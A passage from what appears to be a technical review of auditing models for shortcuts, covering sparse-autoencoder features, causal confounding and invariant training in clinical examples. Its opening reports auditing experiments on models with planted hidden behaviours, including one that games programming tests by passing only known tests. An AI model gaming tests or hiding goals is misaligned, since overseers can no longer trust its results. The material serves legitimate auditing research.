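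With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another language model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. None of these tools requires access to the model's activations. Dictionary features provided little benefit on any of the four types of model.

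In one case, however, features made a large difference. The agent recognised one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features, because seeing features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The dictionary showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which were a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Similarly, an auditor of a clinical model could see a feature for a section heading but never check whether the heading changes the prediction.

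Two parts of the design weaken the evidence against feature inspection. The tool listed the features that were most active on 50 general prompts, not those with the largest effect on the output, so the experiment tested only part of the inspection procedure. The agent also used a small language model that is now more than a year old, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools. On the other hand, allowing the agent ten guesses made success easier. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an auditor using features would report one in a model that has none.

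### General features with gaps

Several known weaknesses of dictionaries make it unsafe to conclude that a model ignores a cue because no feature represents it.

One weakness arises when a general concept and a specific one occur together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a feature that appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed words and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. Yet the feature was inactive on the word "short", because a separate feature for that word encoded the information about its first letter instead.

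The penalty on feature strengths encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word's other properties. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum would need a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature has a smaller penalty.

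Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by ablation. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. Once they had taken the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, removing the rest of it made no significant difference. They found this problem, which they call absorption, in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It became more common as dictionaries grew larger or used fewer features at a time. None of the dictionaries' first-letter features matched an ordinary probe trained to recognise first letters.

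In a clinical model, a feature for a hospital's template could be inactive wherever a more specific feature, such as one for a particular heading, had absorbed it. Removing the template feature would then leave part of the shortcut in the more specific feature, whose label might look harmless. Individual neurons in image networks can have a related problem. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they only partly separate spurious features from others, to a degree that depends on the type of network.

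Features can also miss cases that closely resemble the ones they detect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 15 passages that activated each feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Of 1,347 features with clear meanings, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not fully explain these failures, because human judges rated 79 per cent of 62 failed passages as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 per cent for genuine activating passages.

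About 94 per cent of the clear features responded to more than half of the new passages. But average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so an auditor who chooses a larger dictionary to catch rarer cues may get less reliable features. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active fairly often, so the results may not apply to a template that appears in few notes.

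### Wrong labels and missing information

Even if the right feature exists, its automatic label may hide it. Kantamneni and colleagues give several examples from their datasets.

| What the feature separated | AUROC | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot text from human text, through punctuation | 0.82 | Statistical or numerical data and measurements |
| Places in Italy from other places | 0.99 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
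| News on one topic from other news, apparently through text length | 0.99 | Mathematical or programming notation |

The researchers recognised the punctuation cue by looking at the text, and someone who read only the labels would have missed it. The last example is particularly relevant to hospital notes, because length could be a shortcut if sicker patients have longer notes, and a reader could not tell that from a label about mathematical notation.

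A cue may also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Developers usually report how much of the total variation in the activations their dictionary explains, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) shows that this figure can be very misleading. Many language models produce a few extremely large values that depend little on the text, so most of the variation lies along a single direction. A dictionary can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly while doing poorly on everything else.

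If w is the share of variation along the dominant direction, and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

share unexplained outside the direction ≈ total share unexplained ÷ (1 − w)

For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variation outside the dominant direction, 1 − w, is about 0.11 per cent. The dictionary left about 0.04 per cent of the total variation unexplained, but this was 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction. For DINOv2, an image encoder, the dictionary left 1.3 per cent of the total unexplained, which was 34 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction. A dictionary that seems nearly perfect could therefore miss much of what distinguishes one text or image from another.

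Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose training one dictionary on four language models, using it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, and training a second dictionary on what the first fails to reconstruct, so that this remainder can be inspected directly. To test the method, they trained models to promote an invented dessert brand, defend ancient astronomy or advocate a parody religion. They ranked features by how much more active each was on texts showing the planted behaviour than on ordinary texts.

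In the second dictionary, a feature for the planted behaviour ranked first in all six runs. In an ordinary dictionary for the same model, the best such feature ranked twelfth on average. An auditor might still find it there, since they might well read the first 20 features. The test wasn't blind, because the researchers already had texts that showed the behaviour. The second dictionary also needs new training and new labels for every model. A flaw common to all the reference models won't stand out, so an audit of clinical models could miss a shortcut that every reference model had learned.

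### Features that change between training runs

Many features don't recur when researchers train a dictionary again, as happened with the patient-record model described earlier. For Llama-3-8B, Delisle and Tan cite a study in which only 30 per cent recurred. In GPT-2, an older language model, they found that the features with the largest effects were less likely to recur than features chosen at random. They ranked features by how much removing them harmed the model's next-word predictions, then looked for close matches in a second training run. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

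The dominant direction explains most of this. Suppose it contributes (10, 0) to an activation. One feature with direction (1, 0) could reconstruct it, but so could two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and strengths of 6.25 each, because their second components cancel. Another training run could just as well use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Removing the (0.8, 0.6) feature leaves (5, −3.75), which changes the second component from 0 to −3.75. The feature then looks important mainly because removing it upsets the cancellation. In four models, removing only the parts of features outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage.

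Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting the dominant direction before they train the dictionary and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 4 and 39.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred without this change, and between 73 and 99.5 per cent recurred with it. The dictionaries also reconstructed the rest of the activation more accurately. The error fell by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. An auditor who already has a dictionary can instead drop the features that partly follow the dominant direction and rank the rest. This removed at most 4 per cent of the features, and between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred.

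The repair makes the top of the list more reliable, but even with it, only 44 to 68 per cent of features across the whole dictionary recurred. An auditor who uses the repair should test the subtracted direction separately, because the dictionary no longer has to represent it.

The problem doesn't affect every dictionary. Two Gemma models already had stable top features, as did dictionaries trained with a direct penalty on feature strengths instead of the TopK rule. The study included no clinical models, and it measured effects on next-word prediction. SHIFT and similar procedures instead rank features by their effect on a classifier, which may depend less on the dominant direction.

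### Cost, labels and prior suspicion

The table compares feature inspection with the main alternatives. It lists probes twice because an auditor can train one to predict either the outcome or a suspected cue.

| Method | Main cost | Labels needed | Must someone suspect the shortcut first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | Training and labelling a dictionary for each model, then reading and testing the leading features | None to list features; outcome labels, and often cue labels, to test a repair | No, but someone must recognise the cue |
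| Probe for the outcome | Fitting a small classifier and finding the text or images with the highest scores | Outcome | No, but several cues may be mixed in one direction |
| Probe for a cue | Fitting a small classifier | Cue | Yes |
| Saliency maps | One or more extra passes through the model for each image | None | In practice, usually yes; uninformed users in the study by Adebayo and colleagues did not reject flawed networks |
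| Input deletion | Running the model again on each edited record | None | Yes, unless the auditor deletes every part in turn |

Input deletion is the only method in the table that changes the record itself, so it tests reliance most directly. It can also be used as a repair, and in one of Mu and Chen's comparisons it worked almost as well as suppressing features.

Without training a dictionary, an auditor could delete each section of a note in turn and check whether the model's prediction changes. This would work less well for cues that have no fixed place in the record, such as the sharpness of an X-ray or a department's writing style. Dictionary features are more useful for these cues, if the auditor can recognise what the features represent.

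## Confounding as causal inference treats it

Deleting a template from a note shows whether a model relies on the template, but not why the template and death go together. The right repair depends on that reason. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed part of the world, has tools for investigating it. It usually starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

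### Three graphs behind one word

Papers on shortcuts use "confounding" for at least three situations, which have different graphs:

template ← hospital → death

collapsed lung → chest drain

pneumonia → inclusion in the dataset ← pacemaker

In the template graph, the hospital is a common cause. The remedy is to compare patients within the same hospital or to reweight the training data so that the template is equally common at every hospital.

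The drain is a consequence of the disease, so there is no common cause to adjust for, and the correlation will appear at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs. Developers should instead train and test the model on X-rays taken before treatment, when a warning is useful. A repair designed for a common cause could do harm. For example, forcing the model to give patients with and without drains the same average score would make it ignore much of the evidence of disease, because patients with drains are far more likely to have a collapsed lung.

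The pacemaker graph describes selection. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have pneumonia, 100 have a pacemaker, and the two are unrelated, so 10 patients have both. A research archive keeps the X-rays of everyone with pneumonia and, from a heart study, everyone with a pacemaker. Of its 190 patients, only 10 of the 100 with a pacemaker have pneumonia, but all 90 without one do. A model trained on the archive can learn that a missing pacemaker means pneumonia, which is untrue in the hospital. The remedy is to add some of the 810 patients with neither condition. If the archive had kept a random tenth of them, each could count ten times in training, but weighting can't help when the archive has none of them.

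Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe a real case of selection in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Doctors usually biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results leaves out most lesions that look harmless.

### Adjusting for the hospital

To see how adjustment works, suppose hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each. At A, 20 per cent of patients die and 90 per cent of notes use the long template. At B, 5 per cent of patients die and 10 per cent of notes use the template. Within each hospital, use of the template is unrelated to death.

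| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long template | 180 of 900 died (20%) | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 185 of 1,000 died (18.5%) |
| Short template | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) |

In the pooled data, patients with the long template are almost three times as likely to die. Statisticians say that a back-door path connects the template to death, because the path leaves the template against the direction of an arrow, back to the hospital, and then continues to death. The back-door adjustment formula closes this path:

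P(death | do(t)) = Σₕ P(death | t, h) × P(h)

The expression do(t) means that someone sets the template to t for every patient, whatever the hospital would have chosen. The formula averages the death rates for that template across hospitals, weighting each hospital h by its share of all patients. For the long template this gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 per cent. The short template gives the same result, so changing the template would not change the death rate.

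The template would still help a model trained on the pooled notes to predict deaths. As the only predictor, the template has an AUROC of 0.64 across the two hospitals and 0.5 within each. If B then adopted the long template for all its notes, a model that assigns a risk of 18.5 per cent to notes in that template would predict 185 deaths at B, where 50 patients die.

Weighting gives the same answer as the formula. Each patient's weight is the inverse of how often their hospital uses their template, so the 100 patients at B with the long template count ten times each. The five deaths among them count as 50, so one death more or fewer would noticeably change the result. Adjustment becomes impossible when a hospital never uses one of the templates, but it is unreliable well before that, when the template is rare.

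Adjustment becomes impossible when each hospital uses only one template. Suppose A uses the long template for every note, B never does, and the death rates are 20 per cent with it and 5 per cent without it. The adjustment formula requires the death rate of patients at B with the long template, but there are no such patients. A may admit sicker patients, or the two hospitals might have the same death rate if they used the same template. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more notes from the same hospitals would not help. Regression software may still produce an adjusted figure, but only by assuming how the missing patients would have fared. If A used the short template for a tenth of its notes, an analyst could compare the templates at A, though not at B.

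Besides overlap, adjustment requires that the hospital was recorded and that no other common cause remains. If the ward with the sickest patients in each hospital used the long template more often than other wards, adjusting for the hospital would remove only part of the correlation.

### Why the data cannot reveal the graph

Castro and colleagues propose a test for the direction of the causal arrow between an image and its label. They ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease causes both the result and the lesion's appearance. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. The direction then depends on how staff produced the label,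 which isn't in the image files.

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) extends this argument to differences between groups of patients. It describes three ways a dataset can link a disease label to a group, and gives two examples of each, one where the model should use the link and one where it should not.

| What differs between groups | Link the model should use | Link the model should not use |
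|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes which patients of each race appear in the data |
| How the disease looks | Breast density affects how breast cancer appears in men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| How staff assign the label | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | Labelling software reads reports in one language better than in another |

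Observational data alone are not enough to distinguish the two examples in any row. Ordinary training is suitable for the links in the middle column, but those in the right-hand column need different repairs. Resampling can correct a distorted disease rate, and inconsistent labels may need relabelling. Jones and colleagues know of no general repair for an unwanted difference in how the disease looks, except collecting better data.

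Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased hospital where the model will be used, and ask whether the link would still exist there. This gives auditors a specific question to ask clinicians, though the answer may depend on ethics as well as medicine.

### Predictions that should survive a change of template

When the graph is known, it can also guide training. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the idea that a prediction should stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. Let Z be the template and X(z) the note that staff would have written with template z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

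f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all templates z and z′

Hospitals rarely write the same note twice, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant model must meet in ordinary data:

- If the label causes the input, as a disease causes the appearance of an X-ray, predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same label.
- If the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and Z and the label share a common cause, predictions must be independent of Z overall.

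When selection creates the link between Z and the label in data of the second kind, the first condition applies instead, provided the link is purely spurious. Developers can add a penalty to the training loss for violating whichever condition applies. The two conditions generally conflict, so a developer who assumes the wrong causal graph will apply the wrong penalty.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon clothing reviews, using the language model BERT to predict the score. They planted a cue by changing the words "the" and "a", for example to "thexxxxx". With the penalty that matched the graph, swapping the cue changed 1.4 per cent of predicted labels, compared with 2.8 per cent at best with the mismatched penalty. In a test with real differences in sentiment, the mismatched penalty made one set of models more sensitive to the change than they were with no penalty.

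They also trained models on data in which sentiment correlated with the label, then tested them as that correlation reversed. Models without a penalty lost accuracy sharply, and on one task fell below chance. The matching penalty made performance steadier but slightly lowered accuracy on data like the training set.

Meeting the condition doesn't prove invariance, because the condition concerns averages over many records, while invariance is defined for each record. The theory also requires that the useful part of the input has no other connection to Z. The two-hospital example violates this requirement because Hospital A has both sicker patients and more long templates, so real signs of illness correlate with the template. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their penalty discards more information than it should, which in a hospital could include evidence of organ failure.

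### Learning what stays the same across hospitals

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for a representation Φ of the input that has the same relationship with the label in each:

E_A[Y | Φ(X)] = E_B[Y | Φ(X)]

where E_A and E_B are averages at hospitals A and B. In the example, the long template fails this test, because 20 per cent of patients with it die at A and 5 per cent at B. A measure of organ failure passes if equally ill patients die at the same rate in both places.

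The method assumes that misleading correlations vary between the environments and that useful ones don't. If doctors at every hospital treated collapsed lungs the same way, the method would wrongly accept a chest drain as a useful sign of one. External validation has the same weakness when the external data contains the same shortcut.

The practical versions have further problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual linear form can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training. The linear form is also extremely sensitive to which samples are in the data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can very nearly satisfy the method's objective while relying heavily on unstable features for most test inputs. Such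 a classifier does worse than chance if the new environment is different enough.

Test accuracy may not reveal that a model relies on an unstable cue. In simulations in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), some models that relied on one were as accurate as an invariant model, because the cue was too weak to change which answer scored highest. But the error in their predicted probabilities changed between environments. Someone testing a hospital model across sites should therefore compare predicted risks with actual death rates as well as measuring accuracy.

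### Checking for causes that nobody recorded

All these methods need a record of the hospital or the cue. Epidemiologists often handle unrecorded common causes in one of two ways, and both apply to the template.

A negative control is a comparison in which a causal effect is impossible, so any association must have another source. If staff choose the template at discharge, for example, it can't affect whether the patient was on a ventilator on the first day of the stay. If 40 per cent of patients at A and 10 per cent at B were on a ventilator that day, the pooled figures are 37 per cent for notes with the long template and 13 per cent for the others. This gap reveals a common cause even if the analyst doesn't know about the two hospitals. After adjustment for the hospital, both figures are 25 per cent. A remaining gap would have pointed to another source, such as the ward.

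The same logic applies to images. If a network can diagnose pneumonia from the borders of an X-ray after the lungs have been removed from the image, the dataset contains a shortcut, assuming that the borders show no sign of the disease. Zhang and colleagues' detectors of contrast and sharpness, trained only on healthy chests, worked on a similar principle. A negative control must share the hidden cause with the comparison of interest. For example, the days of the week on which patients arrive might not differ between the two hospitals, and arrival day would then give false reassurance as a control.

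Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain an association. For a hidden cause that is either present or absent, and that multiplies the risk of death by g in both groups,

observed ratio = true ratio × (1 + p₁(g − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(g − 1))

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of patients with the hidden cause among those with the long and short template. In the example, the observed ratio is 18.5 ÷ 6.5, or 2.85. An analyst without hospital records could try different values. A cause that quadruples the risk and is present for 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other gives 3.7 ÷ 1.3, which is also 2.85, so the true ratio would be 1. Those are the actual figures for hospital A. If the cause only doubled the risk, a ratio of 1.65 would remain unexplained.

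The E-value, a common summary, is the minimum risk ratio that a hidden cause must have with both the template and death to fully explain the association between them. Here it is 5.1. A weaker link with death can still be enough if the link with the template is stronger, as it is for hospital A. The E-value can't establish whether a hidden cause that strong exists, so people who know the hospitals have to judge that.

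### Shortcut testing

An attribute such as age can be both legitimate evidence and a shortcut in the same model. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposes varying how strongly such a model encodes age and measuring whether its errors become more or less evenly spread across ages.

The researchers trained a network on the NIH chest X-rays to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, and added a second output that predicts age. A setting controlled whether training favored or penalized representing age in the shared layers. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125. For each model, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could predict age from the activations and how much the model's error rates changed with age. After excluding models with an AUROC below 0.8, they looked for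 a correlation between the two measures.

They also altered the training data to check the method. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average. They widened this gap to 11.2 years in one version and brought it close to zero in another. In the table, a negative correlation means models that encode age more strongly have more uneven errors.

| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
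|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, wider age gap | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced ages | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin images | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The test responded as it should when the researchers strengthened or removed the link. It also gave direct evidence that encoding age is different from relying on it. Among models that encoded age equally well, with an average error of about nine years when age was read from them, those trained on balanced data had almost even error rates across ages, while those trained on the wider gap had a disparity of about 47 per cent per decade of life.

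The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't appear to explain this. But the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut for effusion. The two fall on opposite sides of a conventional threshold, which is weak evidence of a real difference between the tasks.

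The method needs a record of the attribute, and it detects a shortcut without measuring its size. It also tests a training procedure, using 125 variants, so it can't be applied to a finished product a hospital has bought.

### Recent tests of disentangling methods

Several methods try to separate the disease from a known cue inside the model. An early example, *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* (Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), penalised a classifier whenever the source of an X-ray could be identified from its internal features. In one setting, the penalty reduced the AUROC for identifying the source from 0.94 to 0.56. In the best case, it raised the AUROC for diagnosis on an outside dataset by 0.13. The penalty also made COVID-19 harder to separate from other pneumonia in the model's features, as expected when source and diagnosis largely coincide.

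Müller and Berens (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. For one task, detecting pleural effusion in the CheXpert X-rays, they selected training images so that the patient's sex predicted effusion in 95 per cent of cases. They then tested the models on balanced data and on data with the link reversed.

The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which shows the model the rare combinations of sex and effusion more often. Adversarial training rewards the model when sex cannot be predicted from its features. The other methods divide the features into a part for effusion and a part for sex, and penalise statistical dependence between the two, measured by distance correlation or an estimate of mutual information.

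| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, link reversed | Sex readable from effusion features (50% is chance) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
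| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

Rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement, and the remaining 0.01 is well within the variation between runs. After rebalancing, sex could still be read from the effusion features in 67 per cent of cases, yet reversing the link reduced the model's performance only slightly. An auditor who measured only what the features encode would have judged this model almost as harshly as the adversarial one, which performed far worse.

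Separating the features helped more on eye scans, where the cue was an artificial image filter. With the link reversed, rebalancing gave an AUROC of 0.90, and adding distance correlation raised it to 0.98. Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the link in training. On the eye scans, the methods clearly helped only when the link held in about 90 per cent of cases or more, but some helped on the chest X-rays at 70 to 85 per cent.

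*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information to separate a diagnosis from several cues at once. In one experiment, the model classified people as young or old from brain scans, with sex and the source of the scan as planted cues. In another, it detected effusion in X-rays, with sex and age as the cues. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Brain scans, same link | Brain scans, reversed | Brain scans, balanced | X-rays, same link | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, balanced |
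|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 27.2 | 70.2 | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| MIMM-X | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

MIMM-X was the most stable method on the brain scans, but rebalancing was almost five percentage points more accurate on the balanced set. On the X-rays, the two methods performed almost equally well when the link was reversed or absent. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the brain-scan training set, which makes training slower. But their own method, MIMM-X, is sensitive to how the parts of its loss are balanced. Without the two components that do this, its accuracy on brain scans with the familiar link was 46.3 per cent, which is below chance.

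Both studies planted known cues, and every method needed labels for them. Rebalancing also can't help when the data is perfectly confounded.

*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes a method that penalises a model for depending too much on shape, texture or brightness, without needing labels for the cue. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues report that it raised a chest X-ray classifier's F1 score from 0.899 to 0.931. But they trained and tested on halves of the same pooled collection. The gain is not evidence that the method removes shortcuts, because a shortcut tied to an image's source would help on both halves.

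### An experiment on the model and a fact about the world

Ablating a feature is also a causal experiment. The auditor changes one thing, holds everything else fixed and observes the result, which is more control than epidemiologists usually have. But because the experiment is on the model, it can't establish whether the cue is a confound, which depends on how the hospitals produced the data.

In a variation on the two-hospital example, each hospital uses the long template for the sicker half of its patients. At both hospitals, about 18.5 per cent of those patients die, compared with 6.5 per cent of the rest. The pooled death rates are the same as before. A model that received only the template would learn the same rule in both versions, and ablating its template feature would have the same effect. But in this version, adjusting for the hospital leaves the death rates unchanged, because the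 template reflects the staff's view of how ill the patient is. Removing the feature would discard real information, though the model might still fail at a hospital that uses the template differently.

Conversely, causal analysis can establish that the template is a confounded cue in the data, but it doesn't show whether a particular model uses it. A model that detects organ failure well may ignore the template.

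The two approaches have developed largely in parallel, as *SHORTKIT-ML* observes of research on shortcut detection in general, but each can help the other. An auditor can use knowledge of the hospitals to decide which features to object to. CAST, for example, suppresses features that a language model classifies as artifacts, and a comparison within hospitals would test whether a given artifact carries information about the patient. Ablation can then show whether the objection matters for the model under audit. Interpretability can also help to check causal analyses that use neural networks. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (Conan, 2025) probes the networks inside estimators of treatment effects for this purpose.

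Features may be most useful for suggesting variables that nobody thought to record. Badgeley and colleagues' matched test of hip-fracture models could reveal only the influence of variables in their data. Suppose an auditor finds an influential feature that responds to a few stock phrases, and a nurse recognises them as phrases that staff on one ward habitually use. The auditor can then find out which ward each patient was on, compare death rates within wards, and repeat the matched test with the ward included.

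### Adjusting for features directly

If the ward was never recorded, the feature itself might serve as a proxy for it. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) tested this idea in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, using real newsgroup posts and European Union laws. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on the text's topic, so they knew that the treatment's true effect was 2.

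They trained a sparse autoencoder with 128 features on numerical representations of the texts. They then selected features that predict the treatment, adding more until the remaining ones added no information about it. They adjusted for the selected features either by matching, which compares treated and untreated texts with similar features, or by double machine learning, which fits one model to predict the treatment and another to predict the outcome. In the table, bias is the average distance from the true effect, and the topic model is an older way of summarising text.

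| Method | Bias, posts on three topics | Treated posts kept | Bias, laws with several topics | Treated laws kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.157 | all | 0.286 | all |
| Topic model, matching | 0.104 | 2.1% | 0.034 | 20.9% |
| All dictionary features, matching | 0.021 | 0.3% | 0.034 | 0.3% |
| Selected dictionary features, matching | 0.027 | 4.8% | 0.031 | 0.4% |
| All dictionary features, double machine learning | 0.054 | all | 0.132 | all |

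Dictionary features removed most of the bias for the newsgroup posts. Language-model descriptions of the selected features made sense. For example, when religion was among the topics, one described references to Bible scripture. For the laws, the older topic model did about as well as dictionary features and kept far more of the data.

The small share of texts kept is another example of the overlap problem. As an analyst adjusts for more features, fewer treated texts have an untreated match, and an estimate based on 0.3 per cent of the treated texts may not apply to the rest. Double machine learning keeps every text, but it hid this problem. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that none contained the true effect in any test.

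The number of selected features also varied, from 22 to 109 of the 128 in ten of the simulations with three topics, probably because many features represented the same topic. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a selected feature as the confounder. Zhong and colleagues suggest checking the list for faults. Something has gone wrong if it lacks a topic that should matter or includes one that makes no sense. A sensible list doesn't prove that the adjustment is complete, and the method can't adjust for anything the text doesn't reflect.

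Even a good feature is an imperfect record of the variable it represents. In the example of hospitals A and B, suppose that nobody recorded the hospital, but a feature is active on 80 per cent of notes from A, whichever template they use, and on none from B. Adjusting for this feature gives death rates of 16.8 per cent with the long template and 11.2 per cent with the short one. The true difference is zero, but the adjustment removes only about half of the original 12-point gap. An auditor reading the notes that activate the feature most strongly would find nothing wrong with it, because they all come from A.

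A feature can also represent something the analyst should not adjust for. If it responds to both organ failure and the hospital, comparing notes with equal feature strength hides real differences in illness. In the pneumonia archive, a feature for pacemakers would be accurate and influential, but adjusting for it could not add back the 810 patients left out of the archive.

Combining ablation with comparisons between hospitals also fails to identify a spurious cue that works the same way everywhere. For example, a feature for portable X-ray machines could predict pneumonia equally well at every hospital. Ablation would show that the model uses the feature, and the comparisons would show that its relationship to pneumonia is stable. Someone would still have to know why staff bring the machine to the bedside and decide whether the model should learn from that decision.
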